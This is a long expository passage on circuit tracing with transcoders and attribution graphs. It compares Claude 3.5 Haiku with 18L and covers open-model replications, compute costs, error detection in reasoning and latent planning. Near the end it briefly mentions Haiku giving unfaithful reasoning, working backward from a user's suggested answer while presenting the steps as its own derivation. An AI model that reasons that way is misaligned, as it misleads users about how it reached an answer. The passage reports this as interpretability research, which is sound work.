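Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared by several. This makes sense because the first layers have to process the words of a particular language and the last layers have to produce them. Haiku had more overlap between languages than the smaller model. The difference was especially large for English-Chinese and French-Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

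The smaller model is presumably 18L, the 18-layer research model, since the paper's acknowledgements name only it and Haiku as research targets. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that general representations of this kind are linked to a model's capabilities. In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, Emmanuel Ameisen said of larger models that sharing concepts across languages "might explain part of the reason why they're smarter". He argued that a model with separate concepts for each language would have to relearn everything for each one.

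That explanation is plausible, but the measurement compares transcoder features, which depend on the transcoder as well as the model. A larger transcoder tends to split a concept into more specific features. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also found that features became less general as the transcoder grew. If the team used a larger transcoder for Haiku than for the smaller model, this splitting should have reduced Haiku's overlap, which would make the higher overlap more convincing.

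Factors other than size could explain Haiku's greater overlap between languages. For example, if the smaller model saw less Chinese text in training, it might have learned fewer concepts that connect Chinese to other languages. More active features could also raise the overlap by chance, although comparison with the baseline guards against this.

### Addition in 18L and Haiku

On two-digit sums, 18L is correct 98.6% of the time and Haiku 100%. But 18L does much better when the prompt starts with "calc:", a cue that Haiku doesn't need.

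Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of features in Haiku and 18L, with some representing approximate size and others representing last digits. The features are less precise in 18L, which the team thinks may explain 18L's errors.

Part of this similarity follows from how such models are built. Suppose a feature receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, as separate inputs. Its preactivation $f(a, b)$ is one contribution from $a$ plus another from $b$, up to a constant, so

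$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both pairs on the left. That makes the right side large too, so the feature must also be active for at least one of the pairs there, whose sums are 4 and 6. No feature can therefore recognise a sum directly from the separate numbers. The models need an intermediate step, which the lookup-table features provide. Finding these features in both models is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't show that the models independently arrived at an unusual solution.

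The difference in precision is also hard to attribute. Haiku may represent numbers more precisely, or its transcoder may describe them more precisely because it has more features.

### What two models can show about scale

Haiku and 18L differ in much more than size. 18L has had only pretraining, while Haiku has also had fine-tuning. Their transcoders differ too. The figures below are for the largest transcoder of each model:

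| | 18L | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Tokens used to train the transcoder | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Type of training text | Pretraining only | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

The comparison can show that a mechanism isn't unique to Haiku. 18L also adds with parallel paths, so neither fine-tuning nor Haiku's size is necessary for this method of addition. The comparison can't show why the models differ. A higher overlap between languages could come from more parameters, better training data, fine-tuning or some combination. Comparing only two models also can't show whether a change is gradual or sudden, or whether it continues in larger models.

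Lindsey and colleagues sometimes claim more than this evidence supports. They write that the use of the same addition features for plain sums and for years in citations appears to have emerged with scale. But they compared the two models' addition features only on plain sums, so they didn't test whether 18L reuses its features in the same way. Elsewhere, they are more careful and list how mechanisms change with scale as an open question.

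A better test would use several models of different sizes, trained on the same data with the same procedure. Each model would also need transcoders of similar quality, since a poorer transcoder would miss more mechanisms. Families of open models come closer to this than Haiku and 18L do.

### Stated and inferred reasons for choosing Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues call Haiku both Anthropic's "lightweight production model" and a "frontier model", which usually means one of the most capable models available. The descriptions can both be accurate, because Haiku was small for a Claude model but far more capable than GPT2-small and the other models in earlier work on transcoder circuits. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's parameter count, so outsiders can't say how large it is.

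Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also in service when the papers appeared, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. When Lindsey and colleagues introduce Haiku, they don't explain why they chose it over these models.

Ameisen and colleagues use 18L for most of their examples but switch to Haiku for the addition case study "because the patterns are clearer". This explains why they chose Haiku over 18L for that task, but not why they chose it over a larger Claude model.

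In an interview with Latent Space, Ameisen gave a more general reason for studying commercial models. He argued that understanding models becomes more important as they improve and more people use them. He compared using a model without this understanding to driving a car that might explode above 60 miles an hour. He also said that much interpretability research needs only an open model, which can sometimes run on a laptop.

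The rest has to be inferred. Several case studies need a fine-tuned model because they concern refusals, admissions of ignorance and explanations of the model's own reasoning, which rules out 18L. The model also has to do the tasks well, since there is little point in looking for a rhyme plan in a model that can't rhyme. Anthropic's other commercial models would presumably have met both requirements. Haiku was most likely chosen over them because a smaller model is easier to trace and takes less compute.

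### What tracing a larger model costs

Most of the cost comes from training the transcoder. Because cross-layer features write to their own layer and every later one, a transcoder with $N$ features in each of $L$ layers needs this many decoder vectors:

$$N\left(L + (L-1) + \cdots + 1\right) = \frac{N L (L+1)}{2}$$

A set of per-layer transcoders needs only $NL$ decoder vectors, so the cross-layer version has $(L+1)/2$ times as many. The first block of 18L has no MLP layer, which leaves 17 MLP layers and makes the factor 9. With 34 MLP layers, the factor would be 17.5. For the same number of features per layer, doubling the number of MLP layers almost quadruples the number of decoder vectors in the cross-layer version. Each vector is also longer in a model with a wider residual stream.

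During training, Ameisen and colleagues divide the features among many chips, which have to combine their partial predictions for every layer. Each chip does as much calculation as it would for per-layer transcoders, but exchanges about $L$ times as much data with the others. The team also has to store the activity of every layer of the original model.

The details behind their estimates for Gemma 2 show where the extra cost of a larger model comes from:

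| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| H100-hours | 210 | 3,844 |

The second run has 2.5 times as many features and three times as many tokens, which together account for a factor of 7.5. The total is about 18 times as high, so the remaining factor of roughly 2.4 comes from the larger model's dimensions.

These estimates also give a rough idea of the compute used to train Haiku's largest transcoder. It had six times as many features as the one assumed for Gemma 2 9B, and the team trained it on about five times as many tokens. If Haiku had the same depth and width as Gemma 2 9B, the training would have taken about 123,000 H100-hours, or five days on 1,000 chips. The real figure could be well above or below this, because Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's dimensions. The estimate also leaves out the smaller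 transcoders that the team trained along the way.

Most university groups could not afford this, but Anthropic trains commercial models and could probably have afforded a transcoder for a somewhat larger Claude model. The quality of the transcoder may be a more serious obstacle. Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the one for 18L, but its reconstruction error was almost twice as high, which left larger parts of the graphs unexplained. It also used 2.7 times as many features per token, which added nodes to the graphs.

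More features would probably help. As the team enlarged the transcoder for Haiku, both the error and the number of active features fell, but they had to increase the sparsity penalty with each size or the number of active features rose. In 18L, however, where they measured how well graphs explain the output, adding features helped a lot at first, then less. A model larger than Haiku would probably need many more features to reach even the same error.

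Each graph also takes longer to compute in a larger model, because each pass through the model is slower and there may be more active features to trace, as in Haiku compared with 18L.

Once the transcoder exists, however, each further prompt takes little time. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture within one or two hours, though follow-up tests can take longer. Being able to reuse the transcoder favours studying one model in depth over studying several briefly, and may be another reason why so many of the case studies concern Haiku.

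### Later work and access to Haiku

After March 2025, Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Haiku again to study line breaking and refusal through attention, which let the researchers build on features and graphs they already knew. These studies don't show whether the company has also traced its larger models.

Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 19 December 2025. On 19 February 2026 it withdrew the model from its own platforms, where requests to it now fail. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service set their own retirement dates, so the model may have remained available there for longer.

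Outsiders never had access to Haiku's internal activity, but they could repeat some of the simpler checks by sending it prompts. For example, they could change the user's suggested answer to the cosine problem and see whether Haiku's reasoning changed to match. Without access to the model, they can't run even these checks. 18L isn't on Anthropic's list of models, so outsiders can't rerun the comparison between it and Haiku.

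Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights long term, so its own researchers should still be able to study Haiku. It also hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

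## The open tools and the reasoning circuits traced with them

Since May 2025, researchers outside Anthropic have been able to make attribution graphs for models they can download. The Haiku findings on reasoning are well suited to replication because most involve short prompts with a known answer. Researchers have traced two-step recall, language and number problems in open models. A team at Meta has also used attribution graphs to detect mistakes in a model's written reasoning.

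### What outsiders can use

The circuit-tracer library takes a model, a set of separately trained transcoders and a prompt. It computes the attribution graph, displays it in the viewer Anthropic developed, and lets users change features in the model and see the new output. According to Hanna and colleagues, earlier open software required users to assemble a dataset and choose a performance measure before they could find a circuit, while circuit-tracer needs only one prompt.

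A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the library keeps their decoder vectors on disk and loads them as needed. Gemma 2 2B then fits on a graphics card with 15 GB of memory, which Google's Colab service offers for free. Larger models need up to 40 GB.

People who don't program can type a prompt into the website Neuronpedia and get a graph within seconds. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reported that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs about two weeks after the release. The site could then generate graphs only for Gemma 2 2B. In August 2025, it added a way to change features in Gemma graphs. It also added graphs for Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. Lin said then that prompts could have at most 64 tokens, too few for most written reasoning.

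Neuronpedia also labels features automatically. It gives a language model the words on which a feature is most active, the words that follow them and the tokens the feature promotes, and asks it to name the pattern. In one of Lin's examples, an older method labelled a feature "citation numbers", while the new one labelled it "say 8" because the next token was always 8. Lin warns that the new method may miss patterns that extend over longer passages. The Haiku team wrote its labels by hand, so a quick graph on Neuronpedia has had much less scrutiny than the published graphs of Haiku.

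The release covers only open models and does not include Haiku's weights or transcoders. Neuronpedia displays the Haiku graphs from the March 2025 paper, so outsiders can inspect the features and judge whether they would have grouped them the same way.

### The released transcoders

The documentation for version 0.5.0 of Hanna and colleagues' library lists transcoders for five families of open models. The table compares them with Anthropic's and with a set that the interpretability company Goodfire trained for GPT-2 Small. The number of features per layer for two of the models comes from two Neuronpedia pages, *Qwen3-4B* and Hanna and Piotrowski's release page, *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*.

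| Model | Size | Transcoder | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | Cross-layer | Up to 30 million |
| 18L | 18 layers | Cross-layer | Up to 10 million |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 layers | Cross-layer | 589,824 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion parameters | Cross-layer | 524,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | Cross-layer | 426,000 or 2.5 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | Per-layer | 16,000 per layer |
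| Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer | 164,000 per layer (4B model) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 to 27 billion | Per-layer | 16,000 or 262,000 per layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer | 131,000, probably per layer |

There is also a per-layer set of transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B. The larger cross-layer set for Gemma 2 2B has about 98,000 features in each of 26 layers, or 2.5 million in total. Haiku's largest transcoder had 12 times as many. The entry for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, is based on a copy of the documentation that another developer uploaded.

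The transcoders for Gemma 3 come from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes a full set for each of the five model sizes. These are skip-transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from an MLP layer's input to its output, so the features only have to account for the rest of the output. The documentation by Hanna and colleagues lists versions for both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model at each size. Researchers can therefore trace one prompt through five related models, or through the same model before and after fine-tuning. Both comparisons would be cleaner than Anthropic's comparison of 18L and Haiku, which differ in both size and training.

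Google DeepMind says the release also includes cross-layer transcoders. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* mentions a set of them, but an example on the card refers to the 270-million-parameter model, so Google may have reused the text across sizes. The library's documentation, however, lists only per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3.

Most groups can study only the models for which transcoders have been released. In their joint survey, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that storing the activity of all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama on 1 billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. They also compared transcoder designs on GPT-2, with 100 million training tokens per transcoder and 260 test prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave the most complete graphs, as Anthropic had found on 18L, but per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. Skip-transcoders predicted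 the MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary per-layer ones, but their graphs of GPT-2 were usually less complete. On Llama 3.2 1B, adding the skip connection helped overall, but less than using the cross-layer design.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a transcoder further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The difference between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure. The graphs' replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so matching the original's predictions more closely doesn't necessarily make the explanations more complete.

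### The capital of Texas in Gemma

Two 2024 papers, by Yang et al. and Biran et al., had already reported signs of two-step recall in open models using other methods. The new question was whether an attribution graph made with the open tools would contain the same steps in a model much weaker than Haiku, and whether the same interventions would work.

Hanna and colleagues used the 2.5-million-feature transcoder to build a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the Dallas prompt from the Haiku study. The graph contains "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When "Oakland" replaces "Dallas" in the prompt, a "California" feature appears. Lindsey and colleagues found the same intermediate step in their graph for a similar prompt, along with direct paths from "Dallas" to "Austin". Haiku's graph also has both kinds of path.

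To test the intermediate step, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activity of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to 10 times their original value. The original value must be their activity on the Oakland prompt, because nothing in the Dallas prompt would activate them. The team applied the change in layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the changed features to have an effect. Gemma's most likely next words changed as follows:

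| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Austin" | 44% | "Sacramento" | 30% |
| "not" | 8% | "San" | 11% |
| "the" | 5% | "Austin" | 9% |
| "Texas" | 4% | "not" | 8% |
| "Fort" | 4% | "the" | 4% |

The second word after the intervention, "San", is probably the start of a city such as San Francisco. The California features seem to have moved the model towards California in general, and the rest of the circuit then favoured the capital. As in Haiku, the experiment shows that the intermediate step can control the answer, but not how much of the original 44% came through that step rather than through the shortcuts.

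Lin suppressed individual steps of the Dallas circuit on Neuronpedia. Without the "Texas" features, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Without the "capital" features, it answered "Texas". The second answer is especially informative because it is the intermediate result, which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin alone would not obviously explain. Lin calls the two results "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit but not proof.

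Two-step recall therefore doesn't require a model as capable as Haiku. But the Haiku and Gemma studies both used cross-layer transcoders, so they could in principle share an error caused by the method.

### The same question without a transcoder

Arora and colleagues traced the circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fine-tuned chat model, using the model's own neurons. With no transcoder, there is no reconstruction error and no need for error nodes. Their procedure has four steps:

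1. Run the model on the question and add up the logits of its five most likely next tokens. Call this sum $m$.
2. Build a linear approximation for this prompt. As in Anthropic's method, this means freezing attention scores and normalisation denominators. The team also freezes the nonlinear part of each neuron's response.
3. Give each neuron a score equal to its activity multiplied by the effect of a small change in that activity on $m$.
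4. Keep every neuron whose score is at least 0.5% of $m$.

In symbols, the score of a neuron with activity $v$ on the prompt $x$ is

$$\text{score}(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where the derivative comes from the linear approximation. The MLP layers of Llama also multiply pairs of numbers together, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit for a product. The team gives half to each factor, which keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer.

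For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. Their scores add up to more than 100% of $m$ because the same influence can pass through several neurons in a row. The team also manually excluded 12 neurons from its circuits.

The researchers then picked out 23 neurons whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which match the groups in the Haiku graph. The match is striking, but the team knew the Haiku categories in advance, and the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit. The labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un".

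The interventions are more convincing. The researchers multiplied the activity of each group by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way their labels suggest, while scaling the "state" group left it unchanged. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, produced the capitals of other states.

The team also tested one "say a capital" neuron on a set of 50 questions about different cities. By scaling its activity between zero and twice the normal level, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of cases. This is the broadest test of the circuit in any of the three models, and it agrees with what Lin found in Gemma:

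| Step changed | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place suppressed | Capitals of other states | "Albany" | Capitals of other states |
| "Capital" step suppressed or rescaled | Words that aren't capitals | "Texas" | The state, for most of 50 questions |
| "California" added in place of "Texas" | "Sacramento" | "Sacramento" | Not reported |

In the first row, the Haiku team suppressed the "Dallas" features, while the other two suppressed "Texas". The researchers found the intermediate step in Llama without using transcoders, so transcoders probably didn't create it. Of all the Haiku findings about reasoning, this one has the best support from open models.

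Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their approach avoids training a transcoder but leaves more work for the person interpreting the circuit.

### Language and grammar

Hanna and colleagues also gave Gemma 2 2B the start of a Spanish sentence, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). The model continues with "baloncesto" ("basketball"). The graph, which uses per-layer transcoders, contains one group of features for basketball and another for Spanish and other non-English languages.

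The team set the Spanish features to −2 times their original activity at every position, and the model continued the text with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed but the topic stayed the same, so Gemma evidently represents language and topic at least partly separately.

This is much weaker evidence than Anthropic has for Haiku. The published comparison is one sampled continuation with the intervention and one without, and the experiment tests only the language features. In Haiku, researchers also moved concept features from English prompts into French and Chinese ones, and only a transfer like this shows that several languages use the same features for a concept. The joint survey by Lindsey and colleagues includes a Gemma graph for the French prompt about the opposite of "petit", which would be a natural prompt for testing such a transfer.

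Graphs that explain attention could supply the step missing from Haiku's antonym circuit. Lin and colleagues describe such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with separate nodes for attention. When a user selects one of these nodes, the viewer lists the features that led the model to attend from one position to another. Their published example, a graph for the Dallas prompt, shows attention nodes as triangles and transcoder features as circles.

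The open tools have also shown how a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, uses grammar to read the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file". The fragment could continue with "he was arrested", where the file is what the suspect changed, or with "was discarded", where the file is the subject of a new clause. Features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence affect which reading the model takes, and Lindsey and colleagues report that changing these features changes the continuation. Hanna and Mueller had found this mechanism earlier, so recovering it is a useful check on transcoder graphs.

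### Comparing and adding numbers

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests whether a cross-layer transcoder would lead to a mechanism already known in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to complete the second year with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found neurons in it that work together to promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

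The company trained its transcoder on 100 million tokens. On average, 79 features were active at a time, and the replacement model chose the same token as the original 59% of the time, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 most influential features for each of the top ten answers. They then measured how strongly each feature $f$ promotes every possible ending $t$:

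$$\text{score}(f,t) = \left\langle \sum_{i \ge \ell} a_f\,\mathbf{d}_f^{\,i},\; \mathbf{u}_t \right\rangle$$

Here $a_f$ is the feature's activity, $\mathbf{d}_f^{\,i}$ is what it writes to layer $i$, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of $t$. Repeating this for about 100 starting years gives a grid that can be compared with the earlier grids for neurons.

Judging by their text examples, some of the features fit the task well. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" activates before later dates in passages full of years, including one written in Roman numerals. Another activates before the largest number in lists of prices, percentages and measurements.

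The grids show something different:

- The first feature promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, whatever the starting year. It promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790.
- The second promotes numbers above about 15 and suppresses smaller ones, also with little regard to the starting year.
- A third has an effect only if the starting year is between 6 and 14. It promotes endings from 10 to about 30 and suppresses higher ones.

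Preferring large numbers gives the right answer more often than chance, but it doesn't require comparing them with the starting year. The neurons from the 2023 study respond to the starting year much more consistently. Goodfire suggests that the grids may be misleading because they show each feature's effect in isolation, while in the model the features act together. The choice of features may also explain part of the difference. Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, while the 2023 study combined statistics from many. One would expect a graph for 1711 to include features that work only for years near 11.

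Lindsey and colleagues offer another explanation in the joint survey. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features at a time, which favours narrow features even if the model uses a broader rule. They also mention a feature in Goodfire's graph that promotes even endings after odd starting years, which does not help with the task.

The account of addition in Haiku left open whether the lookup-table features are separate heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues had described in open models, or pieces of the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark had reported. Lindsey and colleagues now think that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate pieces, because they are trained to preserve the information in the model's activity but not its shape. Transcoders would break up a helix in any model, so finding the same features in Gemma or Llama wouldn't show which description is right.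 Nikankin and colleagues provide better independent support for Anthropic's description because they found their heuristics in neurons.

A similar doubt applies to rhymes. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as "-ent". Lindsey and colleagues can't tell whether models combine these imperfect clues or the transcoder has split up a single, more accurate representation.

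### Detecting mistakes in written reasoning

The Haiku team closely studied a few graphs to compare faithful with unfaithful reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could use thousands of graphs, without a person inspecting them, to tell correct from incorrect reasoning. They call their method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification.

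The researchers trained a per-layer transcoder for each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model then solved three kinds of problems: expressions in Boolean logic (combinations of true and false), arithmetic expressions with several operations, and school mathematics problems from a public test called GSM8K. Software could check each step of the first two kinds. For GSM8K, a larger Llama model judged the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of its judgements.

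For each step, the team built an attribution graph, pruned it and reduced it to a list of numbers describing its properties, including how many features remained, how active and influential they were, how they were distributed over the layers and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

The researchers report the result as AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking 100%. The columns in the middle of the table show which problems the classifier learned from:

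| Tested on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K | All three | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 61.6 | 45.8 | 65.2 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 69.6 | 92.5 | 55.1 | 90.5 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | 44.4 | 57.0 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 62.6 |

When trained and tested on the same kind of problem, the classifier beat every alternative that used the model's output probabilities or its internal activity without a graph. Simple classifiers trained on the average activity during a step scored 53 to 56, barely better than guessing.

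The classifier transferred poorly to new kinds of problem. One trained on GSM8K was almost useless on arithmetic, although GSM8K problems involve a lot of arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different traces in the graph. Training on all three kinds of problem at once recovered most of the accuracy, so the traces don't conflict. A user would still need labelled mistakes from each new kind of problem.

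Even at its best, the classifier flags too many correct steps to be a usable error detector. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in arithmetic, it also flags 37% of the correct ones, compared with 80% for GSM8K and 79% for Boolean problems. Only 0.2% of Boolean steps are wrong, so in 100,000 steps the classifier would catch 190 of the 200 mistakes and raise about 79,000 false alarms. The team presents the method as a scientific instrument and says it takes too much computation for practical checking.

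It is also unclear how much the graph itself contributes. On arithmetic, leaving out the statistics on feature activity and influence lowered the score from 92.5 to 88.3, while leaving out the measures of graph connectivity lowered it only to 90.9. The three groups of measures probably overlap, so these drops may understate how informative each group is. But none of the alternatives in the comparison used transcoder features without a graph, and a classifier that did might score nearly as well with much less computation.

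Zhao and colleagues then used the classifier to find and correct a mistake. To evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model first added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 when it should have added 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the warning to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication, which was unusually active. When they set this feature to zero and resumed from the same point, the model added 14 and 7, multiplied the result by 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that wasn't active enough.

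Each of these corrections is a single example, and the team chose the features by interpreting what they represent. Suppressing a multiplication feature in the last layer makes the model less likely to multiply next, whether or not multiplying is a mistake. The experiment therefore shows where the wrong choice reached the output, but not why the model made it. The team also analyzed a version of Llama with transcoders in place of the MLP layers, and the unmodified model may respond differently.

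A reasoning step can be wrong without being unfaithful, as with an honest mistake in addition. Haiku's reasoning was unfaithful when it worked backward from the user's hint, and this classifier wasn't trained to recognise that. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues wrote that no one had yet used circuits to systematically study unfaithful reasoning. Outside researchers are well placed to try this on Llama, since Lin and colleagues report that circuit-tracer can now load the transcoders from Meta's study.

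### Why a reasoning model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models are language models trained further to write long chains of thought. They often write "Wait" and reconsider an earlier step, which researchers call backtracking. Haiku wasn't a reasoning model, so the March 2025 graphs don't cover backtracking.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces a reasoning circuit by comparing a reasoning model with the base model it came from. An ordinary transcoder describes everything an MLP layer does, but these adapters describe only what the reasoning training changed. They need very few active features, 1.4 on average in the version used for the graph. The attribution graph shows how these features interact with one another, the prompt and the output through the base model, which is treated as fixed.

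In the graph for "Wait", the largest contributions came from adapter features that promote words for backtracking. The graphs were similar when the model backtracked mid-reasoning and when a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse it. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* interprets the result as support for an earlier finding that reasoning training repurposes representations the base model already had. Anthropic proposed something similar for refusal in Haiku, where fine-tuning seemed to connect existing concepts of harm to a new response. The open study has the advantage of access to the model before and after the reasoning training.

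## Do open models plan ahead?

In about half of the couplets that Anthropic examined, Haiku represents a possible rhyming word before it starts the second line, and changing that word changes the line. Several groups have looked for similar planning in open models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One reports planning in every model it tested, starting at 1 billion parameters. Another found that a small Gemma model improvises a couplet that Haiku plans. A third found that only one of 14 models uses rhyme information from the token position where Haiku keeps its plan. Much of the disagreement comes from the groups' different definitions and tests of planning.

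### What the studies count as planning

It is not enough that a researcher can predict a model's later words from its internal activity. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Many of its future tokens would be easy to predict, but the task requires no planning. They therefore set two conditions:

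- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later, with at least one other token in between.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for the planned one.

For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing this representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" after "is". That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

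Some earlier evidence doesn't meet these conditions. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties of a response from the model's activity before it started writing. In Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes did better on larger models within each family, but not across families. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with stories in which the model has to introduce an animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well. But when the researchers replaced the activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, so they seem to make little use of the information the probe used.

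Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, apply a strict test to the features of sparse autoencoders. A feature counts as a plan for a later word only if that word is among the tokens the feature promotes most. Subtracting the feature must also change the next token, change at least one more token before the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output.

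Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, also look for both forward and backward planning. In their couplets, however, the planned item can be any word in a rhyme family, such as the words that rhyme with "light". Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, test only forward planning, by checking whether the activity at a given position determines the rhyme.

| Study | Open models | Tasks | What an intervention has to change |
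|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | A couplet and 60 programs | The next token, the words in between and the planned word |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Grammar and couplets | The planned word, and earlier words so that they suit it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Couplets and questions | The rhyme or answer, and the words leading up to it |
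| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Couplets | The rhyme |

### Planning one word ahead

The best evidence of planning in open models comes from the choice between "a" and "an". A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose the article before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models on 458 such prompts. All five did well when the noun required "a". When it required "an", the two smallest models still wrote "a" every time, the 4B and 8B models did better, and the 14B model was right more than 80% of the time.

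The smaller models sometimes work out a later word without using it to choose the verb before it. Given a sentence in which there were five dogs and four left, they write "there are 1 dog". Models with 8B or more parameters always chose "is" correctly.

In the attribution graphs for the 14B model, features for "accountant" are active before the article and activate features that promote "an". To test this effect, the researchers set the noun features to zero on prompts where a model had succeeded and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Removing the features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. The same changes had almost no effect on "a", which the models write by default. Strengthening randomly chosen features didn't make "an" more likely.

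The "accountant" features promote "an" mostly through intermediate steps. They could also promote it directly if their vectors resembled the one for "an", so the researchers froze all the other features to leave only the direct effect. The interventions then became much weaker.

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 of their models. Instead of transcoders, they used steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Steering a model from "elephant" towards "whale" at the end of a question also shifted its article from "an" towards "a".

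One objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for a verb and a number. Maar and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, then had it complete "Now there". Steering towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93% of samples and the number 1 in 58%. When the team added "is" to the prompt instead, the model never wrote 1, so the steering must have changed the answer the model was going to give as well as the verb. The effect was unusually strong in this example. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the number to 1 only 9% of the time.

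The ability doesn't extend to every similar task. In Spanish, where the article must match the gender of the noun, the Qwen3 models chose "la" correctly at most 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen found few features for the upcoming noun, and changing them had little effect. They suspect Qwen3's Spanish is too weak, and think that models learn to plan separately for each task, starting with common ones.

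### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning over longer distances in short Python programs. Of 60 tasks that the fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B solves, their method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The results for the other 36 were unclear.

In one task, the model has to write Python code that sorts a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1. When the model is about to write the comma after the list's name, a feature that promotes "1" is already active. Suppressing this feature makes the model close the bracket instead, so the code doesn't specify what to sort by.

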